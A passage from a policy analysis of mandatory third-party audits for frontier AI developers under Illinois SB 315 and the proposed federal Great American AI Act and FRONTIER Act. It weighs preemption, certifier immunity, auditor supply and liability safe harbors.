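Illinois took this course in SB 315, which requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs and reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law and how well the developer's internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

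Developers might also skip a mandatory audit if the fine is small. SB 315 allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If a court counted a year without an audit as one violation, a hypothetical $15 million audit would cost five times the maximum fine. But a large company has strong reasons not to break a safety law openly, and a real audit under SB 315 might cost less than $15 million.

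Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, so an injured person can't sue a developer merely for skipping its audit. Such a rule doesn't ordinarily bar a negligence claim over the injury itself, and a published audit summary might help a plaintiff write a better complaint.

Congress has two proposals that would require audits nationally. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would make frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire a federally licensed certifier, which would report every six months. The bill that followed in July is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Representative Obernolte as sponsor and its text also on Representative Trahan's website. It would create two levels of audit, both based on a developer's finances over the previous three years:

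- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed certifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions were adequate.

A developer could pay its yearly auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result. Violations at either level could cost up to $1 million a day. At that maximum, the penalties for skipping the hypothetical $15 million audit would exceed the savings after about two weeks.

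Neither proposal would shield developers from liability, but they treat state injury law differently. For three years, the June draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office says the draft "expressly does not preempt" common-law remedies. McGuireWoods' note *The Great American AI Act* (2026) therefore warns companies not to assume that the draft would simplify product liability. Under the draft, the family in the health-app case could sue the developer just as it can now.

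The FRONTIER Act does not mention common-law claims. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. Negligence law is very general, so most claims should survive.

A developer could still argue that the FRONTIER Act blocks some injury suits. The Act's ban covers any "other requirement" that creates a new obligation, and in *Riegel*, the medical device case, the Supreme Court treated the duties that juries enforce in injury suits as state "requirements". Suppose the victims of a cyberattack claimed that a careful developer would have hired a second auditor. The developer could reply that a verdict for the victims would impose a new auditing duty, which Congress had reserved to itself. The exception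 for general laws should defeat that reply, but it might take an appeal to find out. Copying the June draft's sentence on common-law remedies into the bill would settle the point.

Both proposals shield the certifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed certifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not get discovery until the court had ruled on any timely motion to dismiss. A certifier that followed the federal rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

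Small organizations may need immunity before they will agree to audit companies whose models could cause billions of dollars in damage. But a careless certifier would then risk only its license and reputation, and victims could not sue it for compensation. The developer's continued liability therefore matters much more under these bills than it would if victims could sue both.

A mandate also needs enough auditors. In a joint letter on California's auditor registration bill, AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not have to hire a licensed certifier until a year after the government had licensed one able to take on a client. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), California is to set up its register of auditors by January 1,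 2029, and from then on unregistered auditors may not perform the audits it covers.

Mandates are hard to pass, too. Earlier versions of four California bills, including the frontier safety law SB 53 and the companion chatbot law SB 243, would have required independent audits. Those two became law without the requirement, and by July 2026 California had not enacted any such audit requirement. But opinion among the leading developers may be shifting. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that an outside testing regime would need years of experimentation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and for the power to block the release of models that failed.

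### What relief could still add

The academics and civil society experts who supported the original SB 813 argued that it would encourage people to adopt AI by providing "trust and legal and regulatory clarity". A developer may well pay more for certainty than it would save on average. If the 25 percent presumption saved a company $10 million on average but also kept its investors from worrying about a huge verdict, the company might pay $15 million for it.

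The certainty a developer gets depends on the safe harbor's wording. A presumption that courts have never interpreted gives them a new question to resolve in every lawsuit, and MGM's experience shows that even a strong federal shield can leave a company unsure whether it is protected. A legislature could provide certainty with less harm to plaintiffs by defining what a careful developer must do and letting injured people prove that a company didn't do it.

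Supporters also say that private certifiers can update their standards faster than legislators can amend a statute. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made this argument for SB 813 in 2026, warning that technical rules written into law might be obsolete before they took effect. The warning is sensible, but the bill the group supported contained no liability shield. The FRONTIER Act would also leave testing methods to certifiers, and the government would revoke a certifier's license if its methods became obsolete. Flexible standards are a reason to use certifiers whether audits are voluntary or compulsory.

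Relief has a stronger justification as a reward for doing more than the law requires. Every company covered by a mandate has to be able to meet it, so it will usually demand less than the most careful developers could do. Until the amendments of August 24, SB 813 had two levels of standards, one for compliance with state law and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. Suppose a developer already had to pay for the basic audit and would need to spend another $3 million to reach the advanced level. Relief worth 10 percent of its $40 million liability would be enough to persuade it to do so, and injured people would give up at most $4 million a year.

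By the same arithmetic, a state could grant liability relief and get nothing in return. Suppose federal law required the $15 million audit and Ohio accepted the result for its own certificate, which would cost the developer another $500,000 in paperwork. The developer would then want the certificate even if the liability shield were worth only $1.4 million. Injured Ohioans would lose most of their claims in exchange for an audit that federal law already required. A state that keeps a safe harbor after an audit becomes compulsory should require something the audit doesn't cover.

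SB 315 and the federal bills concentrate on catastrophes, which leaves many other risks for a voluntary audit to cover. The FRONTIER Act's certifiers would look for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They would not have to test the hypothetical developer's model on questions about medicine doses. A state could offer liability relief to developers that volunteer for an audit of such everyday dangers. But lawsuits work best for the injuries these dangers cause, and developers can afford to pay for them, so people hurt by a certified model would be giving up valuable claims.
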